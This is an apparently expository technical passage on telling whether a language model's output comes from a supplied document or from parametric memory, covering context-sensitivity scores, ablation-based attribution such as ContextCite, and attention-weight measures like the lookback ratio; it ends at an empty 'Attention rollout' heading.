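# Using attention to detect when a language model is reproducing memorised training data

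## Context, memory and attention in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. People often put text such as a contract, a paper or search results into the prompt and ask for a summary or an answer. This text is the supplied context. The model also has a parametric memory, which is whatever its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) retained from the training text. The content of a sentence can come from either source, and it is often impossible to tell which from the sentence alone.

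Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a report on vaccination, and the summary includes the sentence "The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980." The date appears on the report's third page, but also on many web pages that were probably in the training data. A citation to page three would not show that the model took the date from the report, because it could have produced the date from memory and then cited a page that happens to contain it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore separates a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the statement causally depended on the document.

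A language model's citations can be only loosely related to the content of the documents it cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The same kind of edit moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. This is evidence that citations follow surface wording, but it does not show where the answer itself came from.

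Editing the document is a better test of whether an answer comes from the document or from memory. For example, a user can change 1980 to 1987 throughout the report, ask for the summary again, and see which year the model gives. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applied this test to numerical facts in retrieved passages, using six open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In the cases that the test could decide, the models kept the original value between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. The rate depends on the size of the edit. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Answers from memory are therefore a minority in this setting, but common enough to matter to someone who relies on the document.

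### From tokens to the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. Fifty tokens come to about 25 English words, by the count that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, made on one training set. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

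$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=P(t_1)\,P(t_2\mid t_1)\cdots P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token; the alternative is to draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its context sensitivity can be defined as the change in that probability when the supplied context is removed or altered. "Measuring how much a passage depends on the supplied context" covers this measure.

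Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later variant, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

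A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. In every layer, units called attention heads add to the vector first, and then a feed-forward network adds to it again. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

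A feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Researchers have likened it to a store of keys and values, in which a pattern in the vector matches some of the keys and the network adds the corresponding values to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions, reading the current token and earlier ones but never later ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally that components communicate across positions only through attention. The supplied context can therefore affect the next token only through attention, which is the basic reason to look there for signs that a model is using its document.

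Context and memory do not divide cleanly between the attention heads and the feed-forward networks. By the upper layers, the vectors at the positions of the question and of the text already written hold information that lower heads brought over from the document, so a head that reads only the question may pick up the document indirectly. Heads also take part in recall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an old and small model, choosing heads that it could do without on ordinary text. The number of training passages it could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Removing the same number of heads at random also reduced recitation, but made the predictions much worse.

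### The attention formula

Each head turns the vector at every position into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of all the tokens it may read, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

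where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These results are the attention weights. Scores for later tokens count as minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

Suppose the context is the three tokens "declared", "eradicated" and "in", and "in" is the current token. The keys have length 4, so the divisor is 2. The query's dot products with the three keys are 2, 4 and 0.

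| Token | Query × key | Divided by 2 | $e$ to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| declared | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| eradicated | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is 0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), which is (0.335, 0.755). A further matrix maps this to a vector the length of the residual stream, and the head adds it there. If the first two tokens belong to the supplied context and the model generated "in", the head gives 0.91 of its attention to the context at this step. Even GPT-2-XL has 1,200 heads, each with its own figure at every step, so any overall estimate has to combine many such numbers.

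### What the weights retain

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) contrasts parametric memory, which is stored in a model's weights, with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which people can inspect and revise more directly. A model draws on its weights in several ways. Verbatim recall is the word-for-word reproduction of a training passage. A model can also recall a fact without repeating a passage. If it has retained that Paris is the capital of France, it can state this in many ways, most of which did not appear in its training data. The weights also hold general language skills, such as grammar, counting, and the usual structure of a summary. Every sentence a model writes draws on these skills, so asking whether a sentence "came from the weights" is useful only when the question is about its particular content or wording.

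Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that reciting memorised passages, answering questions from memory and answering from a source text rely on partly different parts of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, they identified components of the feed-forward weights that can be altered with little effect on the model's average error, and removed them from three layers. Recitation of memorised passages fell to 3–16% of its former level. Accuracy fell to 74–86% of its original level on questions the model had to answer from memory, and to 93–99% on questions with a source text in the prompt. Logical reasoning was nearly unchanged.

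These boundaries are not sharp, though. The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, so it did not affect memory alone. Among facts, accuracy barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. Near copies fall between recitation and restatement. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists them as approximate memorisation, which researchers detect by counting the changes needed to turn the output into a training text.

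### The usual test of verbatim recall

The standard test is to prompt the model with the first *k* tokens of a passage from its training data, let it continue by greedy decoding, and check whether the next tokens match the original exactly. Carlini and colleagues illustrate it with a phone number. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable. In the version now common, the continuation is also *k* tokens long, and *k* is often 32 or 50. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses 32 and adds a score for partial success, based on how many tokens match. In this literature, "context" often means the opening of the training passage, not a document that a user supplies.

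A model can complete a training passage correctly without recalling it, because some text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues gave passages from one model's training data to a similar-sized model with different training data, which completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. The model trained on them completed 40%. False positives are less common with longer continuations. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with passages from newer entries that the model could not have seen. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate estimated from the newer ones was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) also found that a significant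 share of the passages that pass a 32-token test are guessed from their opening words.

Some researchers doubt that completion shows membership of the training data at all. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted every exact copy of passages that a model had completed, retrained the model from scratch, and found that it still completed about 40% of them. Near duplicates and shorter fragments had stayed in the data, and some of the passages were simple patterns. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near duplicate is training data for all practical purposes. Their reply seems right, since a stricter filter in the same experiments, which also removed partial overlaps, reduced the figure to about 1%. The 40% result mainly shows that "in the training data" should cover more than exact copies.

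Failing the test also proves little. Some memorised text appears only when the model is given a longer opening. Carlini and colleagues deliberately drew a sample rich in repeated passages, and the share that a 6-billion-parameter model completed rose from 33% with 50 tokens of opening to 65% with 450. Greedy decoding also produces only one continuation, so it can miss a passage that has a far higher probability than chance allows. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in a later book by the same author, apart from material that book quotes from older sources. Only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

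### Four properties that come apart

People who ask whether a passage "came from memory" may mean any of four things: that its probability hardly changes when the supplied context changes, that its text is in the training data, that the model recalled it from the weights, or that it is false. The cases below show that each can occur without the others, or nearly so. The first two cases return to the vaccination report, now with a misprint that changes 1980 to 1987.

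| What the model writes | Insensitive to the context | In the training data | Recalled from the weights | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1980", against the misprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "1987", following the misprint | No | No | No | Yes |
| An obscure web page from the training data, copied from the prompt at the user's request | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agency's former head, in a newly worded sentence, though the document names the successor | Yes | Only the fact | Yes | Yes |
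| An invented statistic that appears with or without the document | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A training passage that comes out only when a certain document precedes its opening words | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Cases like the copied web page occur in practice, because people often give models documents that were also in the training data. Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages word for word and found that it did so equally well whether or not it had trained on them. An exact match with training text is therefore no evidence of recall when the same text is in the prompt.

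The last row matters more for detection because a search for context-insensitive text would miss the recall it describes. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of training passages preceded by no document, a related document or an unrelated one. Most of the extractable passages stayed extractable in all three conditions. For passages near the threshold, adding a document could change the result. It more often suppressed recall, but sometimes it made a previously unextractable passage extractable.

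A statement that the supplied context does not support is usually called a contextual hallucination, whether or not it is true. The term applies to "1980" in the first row even though 1980 is the right year.

Which property matters depends on the use. A tenant who wants a summary of a lease needs sentences that depend on the lease, so a correct general statement about tenancy law from the model's memory is still a failure. Copyright disputes depend on recall and on what was in the training data, and Cooper and colleagues note that litigants now frequently cite research on extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies extraction tests to whole books. Privacy also depends on recall, but accuracy makes the harm worse. Earlier attacks recovered real phone numbers and other personal information from models, and a wrong number would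 have exposed nobody. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) points out that knowledge in the weights can go out of date quickly and that models sometimes rely on it and ignore the supplied text, so a user who pastes in this year's staff list may still get last year's director.

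## Measuring how much a passage depends on the supplied context

Context sensitivity compares two probabilities of the same text. Let $C$ be the supplied context, $Q$ the question or instruction, and $Y$ a passage that the model wrote. The context sensitivity of the passage is

$$S(Y)=\log p(Y\mid C,Q)-\log p(Y\mid Q)$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means that the document made no difference, and a score of 2.3 means that it made the passage ten times as likely. A negative score means that it made the passage less likely. Because the probability of a passage is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and each token has a score of its own:

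$$s_i=\log p(y_i\mid C,Q,y_{<i})-\log p(y_i\mid Q,y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is everything the model had written before token $i$. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and the model's earlier sentences are kept in both conditions.

The measure comes from research on machine translation. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) introduced it as pointwise cross-mutual information and used it to find words that become much more likely when the translation model also sees the surrounding text. The passage must be the same in both conditions, so Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, feed the original output back to the model without the context instead of having it generate a new one. One forward pass, a single run of the network over a text, gives the probabilities of all the tokens, so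 the measurement needs one extra pass if the software kept the probabilities from the original generation. It requires access to those probabilities, which closed frontier models do not expose, according to Abbas and colleagues.

### An example with two sentences

Suppose the vaccination report also describes a clinic in the invented town of Lindal, and the model's summary includes the sentences "Lindal vaccinated 412 children" and "Smallpox ended in 1980". The probabilities below are also invented, and each word counts as one token.

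| Word | Probability with the report | Probability without it | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindal | 0.30 | 0.00001 | 10.31 |
| vaccinated | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| 412 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.80 |
| children | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| **First sentence** | | | **20.29** |
| Smallpox | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| ended | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1980 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| **Second sentence** | | | **0.91** |

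The report makes the first sentence about 648 million times as likely, and the second only 2.5 times as likely. Most of the second sentence's small score comes from its first word. The report makes the model more likely to mention smallpox, but after that the model produces the year with or without the report.

Long sentences tend to have larger sums than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, but it also dilutes the score of a sentence in which only one word matters. In the document-editing experiments by Abbas and colleagues, a sentence had roughly a dozen tokens, one of which carried the disputed number. They used AUC to measure how well various scores separated answers that kept the original number from answers that followed the edit. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.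 Averaged over six models, the AUC was 0.67 for a score computed over the whole sentence and 0.79 for one computed at the number itself. The higher figure assumes that the position of the disputed number is known. When they scored every number in the answer instead, the AUC for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Comparing whole distributions

The token score uses only the probability of the word that the model wrote. An alternative is to compare the full next-token distributions with and without the context, $P_C$ and $P_\varnothing$, by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

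$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_C\,\|\,P_\varnothing)=\sum_{t}P_C(t)\log\frac{P_C(t)}{P_\varnothing(t)}$$

The divergence is the average token score over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability with the context, and it is never negative. Suppose the model writes "in", which has a probability of 0.5 with or without the document. With the document, "by" has a probability of 0.4 and "during" has 0.1; without it, these probabilities are swapped. The token score of "in" is 0, but the divergence is 0.42, because the document changed the probabilities of two words that the model did not write.

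Sarti and colleagues compared such measures on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the words that depend on context. KL divergence did at least as well as the probability ratios. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the related Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats the two distributions alike by comparing each with their average. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, a Jensen–Shannon measure at the disputed number had the same average AUC as their own token-level measure. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter less than measuring at the right token. For a single passage, the log-probability difference is easier to interpret because it uses only the probabilities of the words in the passage.

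Choosing what to put in place of the document is harder. If a user's instruction is "Summarise the report" and there is no report, the model will most likely ask for one, so every sentence of the summary becomes less probable, whatever its content. This mostly affects the opening words, since later tokens have the summary so far to build on. Using another document on the same subject avoids the problem, but it may contain some of the same facts.

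### Removing one part at a time

The total score does not identify which part of the document mattered. The obvious way to find out is to remove the parts, called sources, one at a time. A source may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. The leave-one-out score of source $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i=\log p(Y\mid C,Q)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus\{s_i\},Q)$$

and a document with 98 sentences needs 98 passes in addition to the one with the full text. Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" is John.

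ContextCite estimates how much each sentence of the document contributes to a passage by removing many sentences at once, at random. In each ablation, every sentence has an even chance of being removed. For each ablation $v$, a forward pass gives the probability $f(v)$ of the original passage. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which suits a linear model badly, so the method converts each to $\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which can take any value. It then fits a linear surrogate that predicts this value as a constant plus one weight for each remaining sentence. These weights are the attribution scores. The method fits the surrogate with LASSO, which penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This is suitable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

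For example, suppose a document has two relevant sentences, A with a weight of 3 and B with a weight of 2, and the constant is −4.

| Sentences kept | Sum of weights | Sum plus constant | Probability of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores in two ways. The top-*k* log-probability drop is the fall in the passage's log-probability when the *k* highest-scoring sources are missing. In the example, the top-1 drop is log(0.73/0.12), or about 1.8. If one method's favourites cause a larger drop than another's, it has found more influential sources. The linear datamodeling score covers the rest of the ranking. For a fresh set of random ablations, it compares the sums of the scores of the remaining sources with the actual probabilities, using the Spearman correlation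 $\rho$, which looks only at order:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(v_j)\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}\big\}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ji}$ is 1 if ablation $j$ keeps source $i$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the sums 5, 3, 2 and 0 are in the same order as the probabilities, so the score is 1. On real text, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports scores of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries.

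The costs differ widely. The table counts forward passes with an altered context, on top of one pass with the full document.

| Quantity | Extra passes | For 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Total context sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out scores | One per source | 98 |
| ContextCite scores | 32 were enough in the original tests | 32 |
| Top-*k* drop, given the scores | 1 for each *k* | 1 for each *k* |
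| Linear datamodeling score, given the scores | One per test ablation | One per test ablation |

ContextCite needs fewer passes than the document has sentences, because the number of passes grows mainly with how many sentences matter and only slowly with the document's length. Cohen-Wang and colleagues nevertheless say it takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The same passes can be used for every statement in the answer, so scoring a second statement takes almost no extra computation.

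Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. Their program reuses stored computations for the text that precedes the removed source. It also tests whole paragraphs first, then single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. This works because a paragraph's score correlates at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The program can also compute the scores with a small model instead of the large one that wrote the answer. Scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, and scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94.

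The small model is a risky substitute when the aim is to detect recall. It has probably retained fewer facts, so a sentence that the large model could write from memory may look dependent on the document. Abbas and colleagues found that within one model family, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. A high correlation across all the sentences of a document could easily hide this difference.

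ContextCite also has to fit a new surrogate for every answer. This is one reason *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which the next section covers.

### Total influence and the ranking of parts

Many attribution methods rescale their scores to add up to 1 for each passage. This makes the sources of one passage easy to compare but removes the total, which a detector of recall needs to measure how much the passage depends on the document. If three sources contribute 12, 6 and 2 to one passage, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If they contribute 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 to another, the shares are the same, although the second passage hardly depends on the document. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) rescales scores this way but also reports when the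 total is close to zero.

A threshold that depends on the passage has the same defect. Sarti and colleagues mark a token as context-sensitive when its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for that translation. This suits their purpose of finding the words that depend most on context. But a text written almost entirely from memory would usually have a few tokens above this threshold too. The linear datamodeling score can't be used to detect a low total either, because dividing all the attribution scores by 100 leaves their order unchanged. The top-*k* drop does keep the scale.

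A single pass without any of the document measures the total correctly, whereas adding up unscaled leave-one-out scores can give the wrong answer. For example, if the report gives the figure of 412 children in both its summary and its appendix, removing either mention might lower the sentence's log-probability by 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 7. The two scores add up to 0.2, which would make the sentence look independent of the report.

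### From low sensitivity to memory

Using low context sensitivity to detect recall relies on an argument in which each step can fail. The argument is that if a passage would have been about as likely without the document, its content did not come from the document and therefore came from parametric memory.

**Repeated facts.** The first claim can be wrong when the ablation leaves a copy of the information in the input. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied this in long documents with charts and tables. In a sample of questions from a standard benchmark, 19.5% relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as the evidence. In financial reports, about half did. They then covered the marked place and asked the question again, with a copy of the fact still in the input. Across four models, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they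 covered every known copy, 20% to 53% stayed correct. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the gap was large for all four.

Attribution methods handle repetition differently. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite split the credit among the copies, so the marked passage received about a third of the score it would have had as the only source. Sengupta and colleagues designed their measure to give exact duplicates zero each, because neither adds anything to the other. A low score for a single source is therefore weak evidence about the document as a whole. Even covering every copy shows only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model used.

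When the document is removed, the model can still copy from the user's question. If the question is "What happened after smallpox was eradicated in 1980?", the model can copy the year from it. Abbas and colleagues excluded all answers whose value appeared in the question, because their test could not show where such a value came from.

A sentence that follows from the model's own earlier text can score low even if the document influenced it indirectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The document states the year of birth, so the first sentence is sensitive to the document. The second follows from the first by subtraction, and its score is low because the first sentence stays in place when the document is removed. Scoring both sentences as one passage captures the indirect influence but no longer gives each sentence its own score.

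A model's output can depend strongly on its own earlier text, in ways that are hard to predict. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removed single earlier words from a model's written reasoning and measured the change in the next-token distribution. In the two examples it plots, most words made little difference, but a few, some of them far back, made a large one. If one of those words came from a supplied document, the document also affected the later text, and the scores for the later tokens miss that effect.

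Much of any text, including stock phrases, is easy to predict from the few lines before it. Vakilian and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters progressively longer stretches of the preceding text until they predicted the next token correctly and with some confidence. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in reports and book chapters of up to 7,000 tokens. These figures are somewhat inflated because the sample contained only tokens that the models could predict with the full text. The models also needed more context when the test was whether the whole distribution matched. Still, a large share of the tokens in a long answer will have scores near zero because the answer so far already determines them, which reflects general language skill rather than recall of a particular fact or passage.

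A model that has no information about a figure may invent one just as readily with the document as without it. The probability without the document, $p(Y\mid Q)$, helps to recognise some of these cases. It is likely to be high for a well-remembered date, whereas an invented number often has a low probability with or without the document, because many other numbers would have fitted equally well. This doesn't help with stock phrases, whose probability is high in both conditions, or with a false figure that the model produces consistently.

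When the user supplies no document, $C$ is empty, the two terms of $S(Y)$ are identical, and the score is exactly 0 for every passage. A score of 0 is therefore not evidence of memorisation, because the passage would get it whether or not it was memorised. The completion test for verbatim recall still works, because it does not need a document. Similarly, a low score is weak evidence when the document is unrelated to the request. If someone uploads a lease and asks for a limerick about a cat, any limerick should have low sensitivity, whether it is memorised or new.

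### Knowledge and use

A model that could have written a passage without the document may still have used the document. When the document and the model's memory agree, a case covered in a later section, the model may draw on either or both. Trinh and colleagues point out that a low attribution score can therefore mean either that a source is irrelevant or that the model's weights already hold the source's content.

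Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish familiar sources from new ones. They trained models further on a collection of texts about cybersecurity, then gave them six relevant passages with each question, three from that collection and three from texts not used in this training. The further training lowered the scores of three removal-based methods, including ContextCite, which supports the claim that knowledge in the weights tends to reduce sensitivity to the context. But when they used the scores of four methods to classify individual passages as familiar or new, the best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%. This may be partly because they kept only questions that the further-trained model could answer without any passages, so removing even a new passage may have changed little.

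Abbas and colleagues test the argument most directly, by editing documents, but their figures are rough because some models produced few answers from memory.

| Measure | AUC for detecting answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Removing the whole context, scored over the sentence | 0.62–0.75 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.54–0.67 |
| ContextCite, on one model | 0.51 |
| Change at the disputed number when the whole context is removed | 0.70–0.88 |

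All the measures that removed the whole context did better than chance. The order of the rows is consistent with the problem of repeated facts, since a single passage can often be removed without losing the answer, even when the answer came from the documents. The probability of the number without any context was almost as informative as the change in probability when the context was removed, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.81. Measures taken only with the context present were useless on five of the six models.

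This suggests that the scores mainly detect what the model could have supplied from its weights. One 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original number without any documents in 220 cases. When given the edited documents, it kept the original number in 29 of those cases and followed the documents in the other 191. It kept the original in about 3% of the 205 cases in which it could not produce the number without documents. Low sensitivity therefore identifies a group in which answers from memory are more than four times as common, but most answers in that group still came from the documents. The token-level score had an AUC of 0.65 within that group, compared with 0.81 among the numbers that the model could not supply.

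## Estimating that dependence from attention weights

Measuring context sensitivity requires running the model again without the document and choosing what to put in the document's place. Attention weights avoid both steps because the model already computes them as it generates text. They record how much each head attends to the document at each output token. They only estimate dependence on the document, since a head can attend to a passage that has no effect on the next token.

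The program has to label the tokens, collect the weights, choose the heads, deal with attention sinks, and pool the results into one score. How it does these steps can change the score severalfold.

### Labelling tokens and choosing heads

Every token belongs to the supplied context, the question or instruction, the markers that chat software adds, or the output so far. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes only context tokens and newly generated ones. The question needs its own label because a program that counts the whole prompt as context treats attention to the question as attention to the document. An answer that copies "1980" from the user's question would then appear to come from the document.

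The model predicts each output token at the position just before it, so the program reads the token's attention weights there. For "1980" in "Smallpox ended in 1980", it reads the weights at "in". LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a 50-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt produces about 52 million weights.

Many of the heads are of little use for this purpose. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that was given a match report and asked about the shortest field goal by the kicker Neil Rackers. As the model listed kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards in its answer, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to those numbers in the report, but heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words.

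One way to choose which attention weights to use is by layer. *Attention-based attribution* (O'Neill, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial tool that links sentences in clinical notes to the consultation transcript. Doctors compared links from different layers without knowing which layers they came from, and preferred those from about halfway through the model to just before the end. For Qwen2.5-32B, the company settled on layers 38 to 56. However, a sentence that the model wrote from memory can also have a link that looks sensible to a doctor, so the doctors' preferences do not show which layers reveal actual dependence.

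The best layers also differ between models. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a coefficient to each head, the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, a token with little meaning that is often the first one in the prompt. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in many kinds of transformer, including models that process images. The softmax forces each head's weights to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they let a head stay nearly inactive, which limits the repeated mixing of information between tokens that would otherwise make their vectors too similar. Its analysis suggests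 that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

Sinks can distort the score in either direction. If the sink is a marker at the start of the prompt, it lowers the document's share of attention even when the answer depends on the document. If it is a full stop inside the document, it raises that share even when the answer does not depend on the document.

Leaving out the first token is the simplest remedy, but other sinks may remain. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that appear only in the middle layers, in one case more than a thousand tokens into the text. Small base models have few or no sinks of this kind. In one model family, these sinks became more prominent after further training on mathematics. Some developers change the attention mechanism to weaken sinks, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*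 (2026) lists several such changes, including gates and clipping. A program therefore has to check for sinks in each model it is used on.

O'Neill and colleagues use a statistical rule to identify attention sinks. For each input token, they take the logarithm of the median attention it receives across the output, and they treat the token as a sink if the result is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Using the median protects a token that matters to only one sentence of a long answer, because it receives little attention in the other sentences. If the program applied the rule to one sentence at a time, it could discard the word that sentence depended on.

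After removing the sinks, some programs rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This can exaggerate the role of idle heads. Suppose a head gives 0.98 to a sink, 0.015 to the document and 0.005 to the output. Rescaling raises the document's share to 0.75, so a head that moves almost no information counts as strong evidence that the model is using the document. Leaving the weights as they are avoids this.

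### Averages and the lookback ratio

The simplest score is the total weight on the document, averaged over all heads and over the output tokens of the passage. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, this is

$$\bar A(Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|\,L\,H}\sum_{t\in Y}\;\sum_{\ell,h}\;\sum_{i\in C}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,i}$$

where $\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$ when the model predicts output token $t$. This average tends to rise with the length of the document. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the document and 50 output tokens gives 0.95 of it to a document of 1,000 tokens and 0.67 to one of 100, although it is equally indifferent in both cases.

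The lookback ratio, which Chuang and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by using the average weight per token. For one head at one step, with $N$ context tokens and $t-1$ tokens already generated,

$$A(\text{context})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i,\qquad A(\text{new})=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context})+A(\text{new})}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly now has a ratio of 0.5 for a document of any length. But the correction goes too far for a head that concentrates on a few words. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the context, nearly all of it to one date, and 0.4 to the generated text. If the document gains 900 irrelevant tokens, the head may still give the date the same weight, yet its average attention per context token falls to a tenth of what it was. In every row of the table, the head starts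 with 0.6 on the context and 0.4 on the generated text.

| Context tokens | Generated tokens | Average per context token | Average per generated token | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0006 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| 1,000, less a sink with a weight of 0.5 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.2 would flag the sentence when the document has 1,000 tokens but not when it has 100. With the 1,000-token document, it would flag the sentence near the start of an answer but not 150 tokens later. A fixed threshold is therefore misleading unless the documents and answers have similar lengths. The ratio is also undefined for the first output token, because there is no generated text to compare with.

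Each head has its own ratio at each step. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over the tokens of a passage, and a trained classifier then weights the heads. "Detectors that weigh use of the context against use of memory" covers that classifier. As with context sensitivity, it makes sense to score numbers and names separately if only they are in doubt.

### Attention rollout

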